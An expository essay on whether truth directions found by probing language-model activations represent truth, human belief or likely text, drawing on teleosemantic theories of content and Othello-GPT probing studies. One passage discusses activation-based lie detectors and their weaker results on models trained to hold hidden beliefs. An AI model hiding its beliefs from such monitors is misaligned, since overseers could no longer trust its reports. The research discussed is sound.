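# What a language model's truth direction represents: truth, writers' beliefs or likely text

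## How a truth direction is found, and three readings of it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. The program converts the text into long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in space. Since about 2022, researchers have found that in many models the points for true statements ("The city of Paris is in France") lie mostly on one side and the points for false ones ("Rome is the name of a country") mostly on the other. The direction from the false side to the true side is called a *truth direction*.

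Nobody deliberately built the truth direction into the models. The models first learned to predict text, which contains errors, lies, jokes and novels as well as facts. The direction may therefore represent whether a statement is true, what the people who write believe, or something about text alone, such as which sentences usually appear where. These are nearly the same for everyday facts, so it is hard to use such facts to settle which one the direction represents.

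### Tokens, loss and activations

A model works on *tokens*: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its first and longest training has a single goal, the *next-token objective*, which is to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. The penalty for failing is the *loss*. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

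that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came, averaged over all positions. Take the words "The city of Paris is in". If the text goes on with "France" and the model gave "France" a probability of 0.80, the loss at that token is $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$. At a probability of 0.05 it would be about 3.00. The training procedure then nudges the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers) so that the loss on the same text would be slightly smaller next time.

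The formula for the training loss has no term for truth. If a conspiracy page reads "The moon landing was a hoax" and the model gave "hoax" a probability of 0.02, the loss at that token is 3.91, and training raises the probability. Suppose a context is followed by a correct word nine times in ten and by a wrong word once. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.47. Favoring the correct word more than the text does therefore raises the loss, unless the earlier part of the page indicates which word will follow. A model that uses that clue can confidently predict the correct word on some pages and the wrong word on others, which lowers its average loss below 0.33.

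Most models that the public uses then go through *post-training*, which is all the training after text prediction. It consists of imitating good answers and reinforcement learning from human or automatic scoring.

A language model turns each incoming token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers* before it outputs probabilities. Each layer recomputes every vector from its current value and the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at a given token after a given layer is an *activation*. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta with 32 layers. Each of its activations has 4,096 numbers and can be thought of as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Still No Lie Detector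 for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains that the activation at "The" in "The earth is round" therefore contains no information about roundness, so anyone looking for a sign of whether the whole statement is true has to look near its end.

### Fitting a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes only a model's activation and predicts some property of the input text. To train one for truth, researchers write a few hundred or a few thousand statements with known truth values, run each through the model, and store the activation at the last token in a chosen layer. They then look for a rule that separates the activations of true statements from those of false ones. The model's parameters stay fixed. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) and "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to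 imagine'" (true).

Their preferred rule needs no optimisation at all. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

In an invented model with two-dimensional activations, three true statements land at (3, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 4), and three false ones at (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (−2, 3). The averages are (3, 3) for the true statements and (−1, 2) for the false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the truth direction $\theta = (4, 1)$, which weights the first number four times as heavily as the second. The midpoint of the whole set is (1, 2.5). A new statement at (2, 0) is offset from the midpoint by (1, −2.5), and the dot product of that offset with the direction is $4 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2.5) = 1.5$. Because the result is positive, the probe classes the statement as true.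 The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts 1.5 to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.82. The same calculation classes all six original statements correctly.

The more common method, which Poulis and colleagues use, is logistic regression. It keeps the formula $\sigma(w \cdot (h - \mu))$, where $h$ is the activation and $\mu$ the midpoint, but adjusts $w$ repeatedly until the outputs match the labels as well as possible. This $w$ is the truth direction at that layer. The two methods can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark note that if the direction of a second feature is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $w$ to reduce that feature's effect on the output. This may classify the examples better but give a worse estimate of the direction along which the model encodes truth.

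A truth probe locates a pattern that training produced. To check whether a probe could find a dividing line in anything, given thousands of dimensions, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random parameters and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking of true above false, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements held back from fitting. With the trained parameters, all four scored 1.0.

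Speaking of "the" truth direction is a simplification, because each one is specific to a model, a layer and the statements used to fit it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from an earlier finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that statements with and without "not" need two dimensions rather than one. Poulis and colleagues found that this depends on the layer. Probes from early layers label true negated sentences as false and false ones as true, but this reversal is gone by the middle layers.

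### From a fact to an activation

A program that receives only text could come to have a truth direction through a long chain of causes. For example, Baghdad is in Iraq. People live there, visit or look at a map, and come to believe it. Some of them have a reason to write it down. As their sentences accumulate, certain tokens become likely after certain others. Training encodes those statistics in the parameters, and when the model receives a statement about Baghdad, the parameters and its tokens together produce an activation.

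*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes the middle of this chain in terms of writers who form an intention to communicate something based on their beliefs and desires. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses the same scheme and gives the example of a coin toss, where the same word, "heads", may come from someone who saw the coin and is reporting the result or from someone who didn't see it and is guessing.

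Each link between the facts and what a model learns can fail. Writers can hold false beliefs. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a statement from the US Centers for Disease Control that most studies suggest Covid vaccines are safe with a claim from the conspiracy site InfoWars that contaminants in them can trigger cancer. Writers can write things they don't believe, because they are lying or telling a story, and some text, such as automatically generated pages, has no intention behind it. People seldom write down what everyone knows, so token statistics can differ from what people would assert if asked. The model may also have learned those statistics badly.

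During this training, the model receives only tokens. Some have concluded from this that nothing in it could track truth; Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model just does "sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. They note that natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that a model might track truth, since whether doing so helps it predict text depends on the text.

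There is some reason to think it does help. Joshi and colleagues propose that reliable writers resemble one another in style and in the claims they make, so a model gains by working out which sort of writer produced the text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler version, in which false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can raise the probability of the second. This pattern brought the loss below 0.33 in the example above. But we can't tell from it whether the model registers "this is false", "informed people deny this" or "this is the kind of page where odd claims follow".

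### Three readings

A state's *content* is what it represents, and the content determines when the state is correct. A fuel gauge reading "full" is correct if the tank is full. If the tank is half empty, the gauge *misrepresents* the fuel level, even if a stuck float explains the reading. The dispute over the truth direction is about what would make an activation correct when a model processes a statement and the activation lands far toward the true side.

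- On the *truth reading*, that state is correct if and only if the statement is true.
- On the *belief reading*, it is correct if and only if human writers, or some group of them, believe the statement or would assert it.
- On the *continuation reading*, it is correct if and only if some fact about text holds: that the statement fits the training text well at that place, or that text of a certain kind is likely to follow it.

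Three statements show how the readings differ. For each one, the table shows whether the state would be correct if the activation were far toward the true side. In the belief column, the relevant group is writers in general.

| Statement | Truth reading | Belief reading | Continuation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bats are blind." | misrepresents | correct | correct |
| "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | correct | correct | misrepresents |
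| "The Earth is flat", on a page that has just called the moon landing a hoax | misrepresents | misrepresents | correct |

The first is a popular misconception, so it separates truth from belief. People repeat it often enough to make it likely text too. The second is true, and anyone who thinks about it briefly believes it, but hardly anyone would write it, so it separates truth from likely text. (After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model that Marks and Tegmark tested gave "France" the highest probability of any country.) The third is false and most writers reject it, but it is likely on that page, so it separates general belief from likely text.

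The belief reading and the continuation reading each have more than one version, and the table's results depend on which version is used. If the relevant group of writers is narrowed to the author of the hoax page, the belief reading gives a different result in the last row and agrees with the continuation reading. The table uses the first version of the continuation reading, which concerns how well the statement itself fits. In the second version, the state concerns the text that comes afterwards. The Paris sentence is then no longer a counterexample, because a sentence that nobody writes can still make accurate text more likely to follow. This second version is much harder to distinguish from the truth reading.

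This matters to anyone who wants to judge a model's honesty from its activations. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) examines "lie detectors" that are truth probes applied to a model's own output. If the direction tracks what people believe, such a detector will miss a popular falsehood and flag an unpopular truth as a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that detectors based on activations did better than chance on models prompted to lie but much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. It concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

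### Why accuracy does not choose between them

Suppose a probe sorts 1,000 new statements about cities into true and false without an error. If every true statement is also widely believed and likely to appear in text, like "Paris is in France", and every false one is neither, like "Baghdad is in China", the score doesn't show which reading is correct. A direction that tracked common belief or likely text would also score 100%.

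Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the usual datasets as well as truth does, among them "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". More data of the same kind would not help much, because researchers need statements with undisputed labels to fit or test a probe. That requirement rules out most of economics, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, along with the unsettled parts of physics and nearly all of philosophy, and leaves the statements that educated people already believe.

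Truth is easier to separate from likely text. Inserting "not" into a false sentence often produces a true but improbable one. Marks and Tegmark say that their statements separate truth from likelihood of appearing in training data, but cannot separate it from what is widely believed.

Labelling mistakes can make a direction that tracks popular belief score slightly higher than one that tracks the truth. If the labeller shares 20 popular misconceptions and marks them all as true, a direction that tracks the truth perfectly scores 98% on the 1,000 statements, while one that tracks popular belief scores 100%. Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It is based on the idea that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. But a direction that tracks popular belief can also meet this condition, at least on questions where nearly everyone has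 an opinion.

Accuracy also does not show that the model itself uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and are based entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his opinions.

Philosophers of mind faced the same trouble decades earlier with frogs, which snap at flies and at other small dark things. They divide it into two problems. The *disjunction problem* is to explain why a state represents F and not "F or whatever else sets it off". The *distality problem* is to explain which link in a causal chain the state at its end represents, the far one or a nearer one that carries the same information.

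## The frog and the magnetic bacterium: how selection is supposed to fix content

When a fly passes a frog, the frog's eyes send a signal to the part of the brain that controls the tongue, and the tongue shoots out. Anything small, dark and moving sets off the same signal, so a frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. Most people would say the frog has made a mistake about the pellet. They are right only if the signal represents something the pellet isn't, such as a fly or food. Philosophers have spent some forty years looking for a rule that determines what such a signal represents.

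The simplest rule is that a state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory and pointed out that it makes error impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. On the crude theory, her belief can't be false, because a small fox caused it and so the content of this kind of belief is "a cat or a small fox". Anything else that caused the belief would be added to its content in the same way. This is the original form of the disjunction problem.

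*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that try to solve the problem by appealing to a representation's history as well as its causes. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because earlier pineal glands helped animals survive and reproduce by secreting it. A damaged gland that secretes none still has that function, so the function sets a standard that the gland fails to meet. Teleosemantic theories use functions in the same way to say when a representation is correct. Several of them also allow functions that come from an animal's own learning rather than from selection over generations, which leaves open whether the training of a language model is enough like selection to count.

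### Flies, food and small dark things

Fodor thought that selection would not settle what the frog's signal means. Suppose that in the frog's pond every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. (He knew that this was unrealistic.) Catching flies and catching small dark moving things then helped the frog's ancestors equally, because every snap that caught a fly also caught a small dark moving thing. A biologist can describe the detector's function either way, and both descriptions fit the record of which frogs survived. But the frog is wrong about the pellet if the signal means "fly" and right if it means "small dark moving thing". Fodor concluded that if the content depends on how we choose to describe the function, nature has not fixed it.

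Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin later built on this argument. Explanations by selection are *extensional*, which means that they stay true when we replace one description with another that picks out the same things. Hutto and Myin infer that such explanations can never single out the one description under which an animal represents its target. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that they don't need to, because a theory of content has to specify when a state is true and when it is false, and it can do that without identifying that description. This is a fair reply when two descriptions always apply to the same things. But the pellet fits one description and not the other, so the theory still has to determine which one gives the state's content.

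The difficulty would remain even if Fodor's pond were full of inedible specks. Karen Neander illustrated this with a population of antelopes in which an altered form of haemoglobin spread. It increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture and so became healthier and had more young. Every step helps to explain why the new haemoglobin spread. The frog's detector has a similar history. It responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog to catch them, and eating them helped it to reproduce. The look of the prey and its food value therefore both help to explain why frogs have the detector.

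### A bacterium with a compass

Some ocean bacteria can't survive in water rich in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field. As *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains, the field lines slope, so swimming along them takes the bacteria down toward the mud. The mud contains relatively little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can follow it upward and die.

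Fred Dretske was looking for a natural case of misrepresentation and thought at first that he had found one. If the alignment of a bacterium's internal magnet represents the direction of oxygen-free water, the bacteria that swim upward have been misled. But if it represents the direction of local magnetic north, nothing has gone wrong inside them, because the bar magnet really did change the local field and their own magnets followed it correctly. The bacteria's evolutionary history doesn't settle which of these the alignment represents. Their ancestors found oxygen-free water by following the field, so selection favoured both finding the water and following the field.

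This is the distality problem, which differs from the problem of the pellet. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, by Garson, explains the difference with toads and worms. People who argue over whether the toad's signal means "worm" or "edible snack" agree that it is about the thing in front of the toad, but disagree about which property it attributes to that thing. The distality problem is about which thing the signal represents. It might be the worm, or it might be the worm-shaped image on the toad's retina, which the worm causes and which in turn causes the signal. Human vision raises the same question. When you see a chair across the room, light from the chair and a pattern of activity in your retinas both carry the information that it is there. You plainly don't represent the light, since you walk over to the chair and try to sit on it.

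Dretske's own theory is that a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ when $C$ in fact holds and, given suitable background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1.$$

A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so indication can't be wrong. But a state can have the function of indicating $C$ and fail to perform it, which allows for error. It is unclear, though, whether the bacterium's magnet has the function of indicating oxygen-free water or magnetic north. Adding a light sensor wouldn't resolve this, because the state that steers the bacterium could then have the function of indicating "local magnetic north or reduced light".

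In 1986, Dretske answered by requiring learning. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound and can learn to detect them by smell too. At any moment we could list the sights, sounds and smells that set off its snake signal, but the list keeps changing, and the snake is what all the versions have in common. Dretske concluded that an animal's signal can have a distant thing as its definite content only if the animal can learn an open-ended range of ways to detect that thing. On this view, if a frog inherits its detector and can't add new triggers to it, its signal has no definite content. That seems too strict, because it would rule out misrepresentation by any inborn sense. Dretske appears to have dropped the general requirement two years later, but that left him without an account of how inborn senses represent distant things.

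### Starting from the meal

Ruth Millikan starts instead with what the animal does with the signal. On her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and the two have evolved, or learned, to work together. Her standard example is the beaver that slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger. Nearby beavers dive, which helps them only if there is danger at that place and time. The slap therefore means "danger here, now". A representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job as it did on the past occasions that explain why such consumers exist.

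In the frog, the consumer is the system that shoots out the tongue. Its job is to provide food, because earlier tongue systems kept frogs alive by doing so. When those systems succeeded, they did so because there was frog food where the signal placed it. So the signal means "frog food here, now", and a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet but not when it snaps at some other edible insect.

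Millikan's rule also deals with distality, the question of why the frog's signal represents food rather than reflected light or an image on the retina. The frog's ancestors would have starved if fly-shaped patterns of light had reached their eyes with no fly behind them, so the food rather than the light explains their success. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* apply the same test to the bacterium. Pointing north doesn't in itself help the bacterium. Its magnets help by moving it away from oxygen, so they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet makes them misrepresent it.

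The signal need not be reliable for selection to fix its content. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, discusses vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the alarm call for an eagle. He supposes that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of these calls. As an illustration with invented numbers, say an eagle is present for only 3 calls in 100, looking up lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, and missing an eagle lowers it by 1,000. Over 100 calls, a monkey that always looks up loses 100 units, while one that never does loses 3,000. Selection will therefore preserve the call even though it is false 97 times in 100. Papineau argues that the call still means "eagle" because looking up benefits a monkey only when there is an eagle. The call does not meet Dretske's definition of indication, which requires the probability of an eagle given the call to be 1, because that probability is only 0.03 here.

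Papineau's general rule is close to Millikan's. If a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end $E$ responds to state $R$ with behaviour $B$, then $R$ represents the condition that ensures that $B$ leads to $E$. He adds that $E$ should be the job of that particular system. A heart's job is to pump blood, for example, and it has done that even if the lungs have put no oxygen in the blood. What the frog's signal means therefore depends on how we divide up the animal. If the tongue system's job is to get food, its signal means "food", as on Millikan's theory. But one could also say that its job is only to get the object into the stomach, and that nourishing the frog is the digestive system's job. The signal would then be correct even when the frog snaps at a pellet. In the 1990s Papineau doubted that animals without beliefs and desires had states with definite contents, and he gave up that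 view only in the 2016 chapter.

Nicholas Shea looks for the relation between an inner state and the world that explains how a system succeeds at a task. The state might correlate with something outside the system, or a set of states might mirror the structure of something outside it. Shea also requires the system to produce the successful outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this condition, while one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. A bacterium that steers by its magnet alone seems similar to the first plant, so on Shea's theory it probably doesn't represent anything. The frog is more likely to count as representing something. If its task is to feed itself, the relation between the signal and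 food explains its success, and Shea's conclusion is close to Millikan's.

### Healthy flies and hidden predators

The main difficulty for theories that start from the use of a signal is that success depends on many conditions. Frogs have only ever benefited from eating flies where there was oxygen and gravity, yet a frog's signal surely doesn't mean "food, and the air contains enough oxygen". Shea has suggested that Millikan could exclude such conditions because they hold whether or not the signal occurs, and so aren't specific to it.

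Other conditions are harder to exclude. A fly that carries an infection may kill the frog, and so may a crow standing nearby. The past snaps that helped frogs were therefore snaps at healthy flies with no crow nearby, and Neander objected that Millikan's rule seems to include all these conditions in the content. Millikan replied that the frog's eyes would then need the function of producing signals that match such a specific condition. They could have that function only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. It isn't clear that this reply is enough, because if nearly all flies in the pond are healthy, a moving speck is good evidence of a healthy fly, much as it is good evidence of food. The reply also makes content depend partly on the producer, whereas many readers had taken Millikan to make it depend only on the consumer.

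Paul Pietroski objects that Millikan's rule can assign a content that the animal knows nothing about. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which gain a mutation that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. It seems natural to say that B means "red", but by Millikan's rule it means something like "no snorf here", because the absence of snorf explains why climbing helped. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, it will walk over to the flag.

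Millikan accepts the result. She distinguishes the property that triggers a state from the property it represents, and says that without this distinction a tortoise could never represent anything as food, since nobody can see nutritional value. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Both can agree that red triggers B, so the red flag doesn't refute them. But it does show that Millikan's contents can be a poor guide to what a creature will do in a new setting. Someone who knew only that B meant "no snorf here" would predict that the kimu keep away from the flag.

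### Starting from what sets the signal off

Neander's theory would predict the walk to the flag. On her view, a perceptual state represents what the producer has the function of responding to, and a producer can acquire that function only for properties that affect it. We can identify the property by separating the candidates and seeing which one still produces the response. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, describes Neander's test for toads, in which a group of cells called T5(2) fires at a passing worm and usually sets off an attack. The cells also fire at a strip of cardboard with the shape and movement of a worm, but not at food without that shape and movement. The cells therefore respond to something small and elongated that moves in the direction of its length.

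By the same reasoning, the frog's signal means "small dark moving thing". This holds even in Fodor's pond, because two properties that always occur together there can still differ in what they cause, and an experimenter can separate them. The signal doesn't represent infections or crows, because frogs' eyes never responded to them. Similarly, the kimu represent red. The bacterium's magnet can't represent oxygen, because oxygen doesn't turn it.

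The drawback of Neander's theory is that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. The theory still allows for error, although some philosophers used to think it didn't. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a brain region, will attack an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Its signal then occurs without anything small and dark present, which her theory also counts as misrepresentation. Neander also argues that her contents are the ones vision scientists need, since they generally hold that the brain represents an object's visible surface before anything less obvious about it.

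So far Neander's rule doesn't exclude the light. The frog's visual system responds to flies by responding to the light they reflect, so it has the function of responding to both. She adds a second clause for this case. When selection favoured responding to one thing as a means of responding to another, and not the reverse, the content is the second thing. Selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to the object that reflected it, so the content is the object.

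Peter Schulte found a case in which this clause picks out too distant a cause. He imagined bugs that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium and so snap at red bugs. The potassium causes the redness and the redness causes the toad's signal, so the toad responds to potassium by responding to red. The clause then gives "potassium" as the content, although Neander wanted perception to represent the visible surface.

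### One object, many images

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, proposed a different explanation of why perceptual states represent objects rather than retinal images. Perceptual systems have *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a response the same while the stimulation at the sense organ varies. Balthazar gives Schulte's figures for a toad looking at an object 1 cm high. The object's image covers 2 degrees of the visual field when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is close, which by simple geometry correspond to distances of about 29 cm and less than 2 cm. The toad's cells respond in the same way to both. An object of that size is present every time the cells fire normally, while the retinal image varies, so on this account the cells represent the object.

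One could still say that the cells represent "this image or that one or the next", and so on through a long list. Schulte rules this out by requiring the content to be the most natural of the normal causes, meaning the one least like a list. Where several natural causes remain, as with the red bug full of potassium, he takes the nearest, which is the color red.

Garson objects that constancy is just one way for many inputs to lead to one response, which Dretske's solution already required, and that Schulte gives no reason for singling it out. Garson says the naturalness condition gets the right answer only because Schulte added it for that purpose. Dretske needs no such condition, because in a rat that can learn new signs of a snake, the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the rat learns, not to a fixed list of stimuli. Garson also thinks the potassium bug example has nothing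 to do with distality, since being red and being rich in potassium are properties of the same bug. Schulte replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that these criticisms don't undermine his proposal and that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable. Garson seems right about the bug, but his alternative still doesn't explain how inborn senses can have distant content, which Schulte's proposal was meant to explain.

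Balthazar adds that constancy gives a reason to choose the object as the content only if the stimulation varied while selection was at work. This restriction matters for any system with a history of selection. Suppose that a species has a constancy mechanism but its ancestors lived in unvarying light, so each colour always produced the same stimulation at the eye. The mechanism could have coped with variation but never had to. The object and one particular kind of stimulation were then both present on every occasion that contributed to selection, so constancy gives no reason to choose the object. Balthazar also argues that colour vision has the same problem even with a varied history, because some property of the stimulation remains constant there too.

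Different wordings of the same fact are to a language model what changing retinal images are to a frog. If a direction responded the same way to "Paris is in France" and "France contains Paris", it would not represent either string of words. But people who believe one of these sentences also believe the other, so this response would fit both the view that the direction represents truth and the view that it represents writers' beliefs.

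### Leaving the content open

Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single right answer about the frog. Daniel Dennett holds that indeterminate content does no harm. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, compares it with vagueness. The word "bald" is useful even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Similarly, the frog's signal could represent its prey even if no further fact settles whether it means "fly" or "food". Bergman thinks there are good reasons not to expect the same indeterminacy in human beliefs. He also thinks his view explains why able people have disagreed about the frog for so long.

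Others want a definite answer. Nicholas Agar proposed "small dark moving frog food" as the content, which combines the properties that mattered to selection. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing accounts fail to solve the problem, and offers a version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

Bergman's position is attractive when applied to frogs, because in a pond the candidate contents nearly always coincide, and nothing we care about depends on the few cases where they don't. Indeterminacy between "true" and "widely believed" would matter more, since people want to use truth directions as lie detectors. Even so, a model's history may not determine which of the two its truth direction represents. In that case, we couldn't call the model's response to a popular falsehood either correct or mistaken.

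### What feeds a text predictor

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the disjunction problem to machine learning. Some researchers have found that large models come to organise their activations in similar ways, and have inferred that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that we can't infer what activations represent from their similarity. We would also need to know what function they serve in the model and how later parts of the model use them. They cite Shea's theory, on which learning can supply such functions without biological evolution.

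Of the rules above, Millikan's looks the most likely to imply that a truth direction is about the facts, since it implies that the frog's signal is about food rather than light or activity in the retina. The rule gives this result for the frog because light doesn't feed it. Many single-celled algae, however, swim toward light and live on it. If a signal steers such a cell, the light that reaches the cell is enough to explain its success, whether that light comes from the sun or a lamp. Millikan's rule therefore gives no reason to say that the signal is about the sun.

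A model trained only to predict text is more like the alga than the frog, because the next-token objective scores the model on matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Neander's second clause has the same problem, because although facts are often among the causes of sentences, this training doesn't favour responding to sentences as a means of responding to facts. Either rule could assign content beyond the text only if the truth of statements explained some of the model's success at prediction that patterns in the text don't already explain.

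## A model trained only on board-game moves

Board games make it easier to test the common view that a system trained only to predict text can represent only text. The test is hard to run on a large language model because nobody can list everything that lies behind the text of the internet. The record of a board game is a list of moves, and anyone who knows the rules can work out the position after each one. Researchers can therefore train a model only on lists of moves and check whether it represents the board.

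### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a record of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3" does not directly show who holds each square.

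In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such records. It had 8 layers, 512 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its parameters started at random values, and nothing in its input gave the rules or indicated that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from roughly 110,000 championship games.

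After training, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second version's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. To check whether the model had just memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a model on the rest. That model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen.

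### Finding the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. Even in the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% they misclassified on a model with random parameters. Probes with an extra layer, which can draw curved boundaries, misclassified only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random model. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not along linear directions.

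In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" one move later, so its representation alternates between the two and no fixed linear boundary separates black from white. Their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer. Truth probes from early layers show a similar reversal with negated sentences, and there too the direction may encode a property that is close to the labelled one but not identical.

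To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, Li and colleagues also changed the activations. They picked a square partway through a game and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They did this in several consecutive layers, because later layers also draw on information from before the change. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed ten moves, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones that were missing. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

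Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a fixed vector for the square at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the added vector.

Later work has mostly supported these findings, with qualifications. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used one set of 132,588 championship games and another of nearly 24 million synthetic games, and concluded that models trained on them learn the game's rules and structure rather than merely memorising patterns. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein describe stricter tests that Vafa and colleagues applied to games, navigation and logic puzzles in 2024. On these tests, models that did well on the older ones varied in how coherent their inner models were.

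Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the model doesn't always work out legal moves from the board. If it did, the full board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the thirtieth move on, the order is often reversed. They suggest that when few squares are empty, the model can find the legal moves by a simpler method. But altering the decoded board late in the game still made the predictions nearly match the altered board (an average of 0.11 errors, against 1.99 without the change), so the model seems to use both methods.

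### The board or the legal moves

The state that the probes read might represent the board, or only the set of legal next moves, which is all the model needs for its next prediction. This is the same kind of disjunction problem as whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

Different boards can allow the same moves. Suppose that, in a row of four squares starting from the edge, the first holds my disc, the next two hold yours, and the fourth is empty. I can play on the fourth square, and I could still play there if the second disc were mine. A state that represented only the legal moves could be the same in both cases, but the probes classify nearly every square correctly, including those that don't affect which moves are legal.

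The interventions are better evidence because they show what the model uses. Changing the disc at E6 makes different moves legal depending on the discs around it, and the model's predictions changed to fit the whole altered board. We would expect this if the vector for that square represents the disc there and later layers combine it with information about other squares. If the vector represented a set of legal moves, adding it should make the same moves more likely in every game.

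The model trained on championship games supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues measured how much each square affected a predicted move. In the model trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, presumably because experts choose moves by looking at the whole board. A list of legal moves would not be enough to predict which one an expert would choose.

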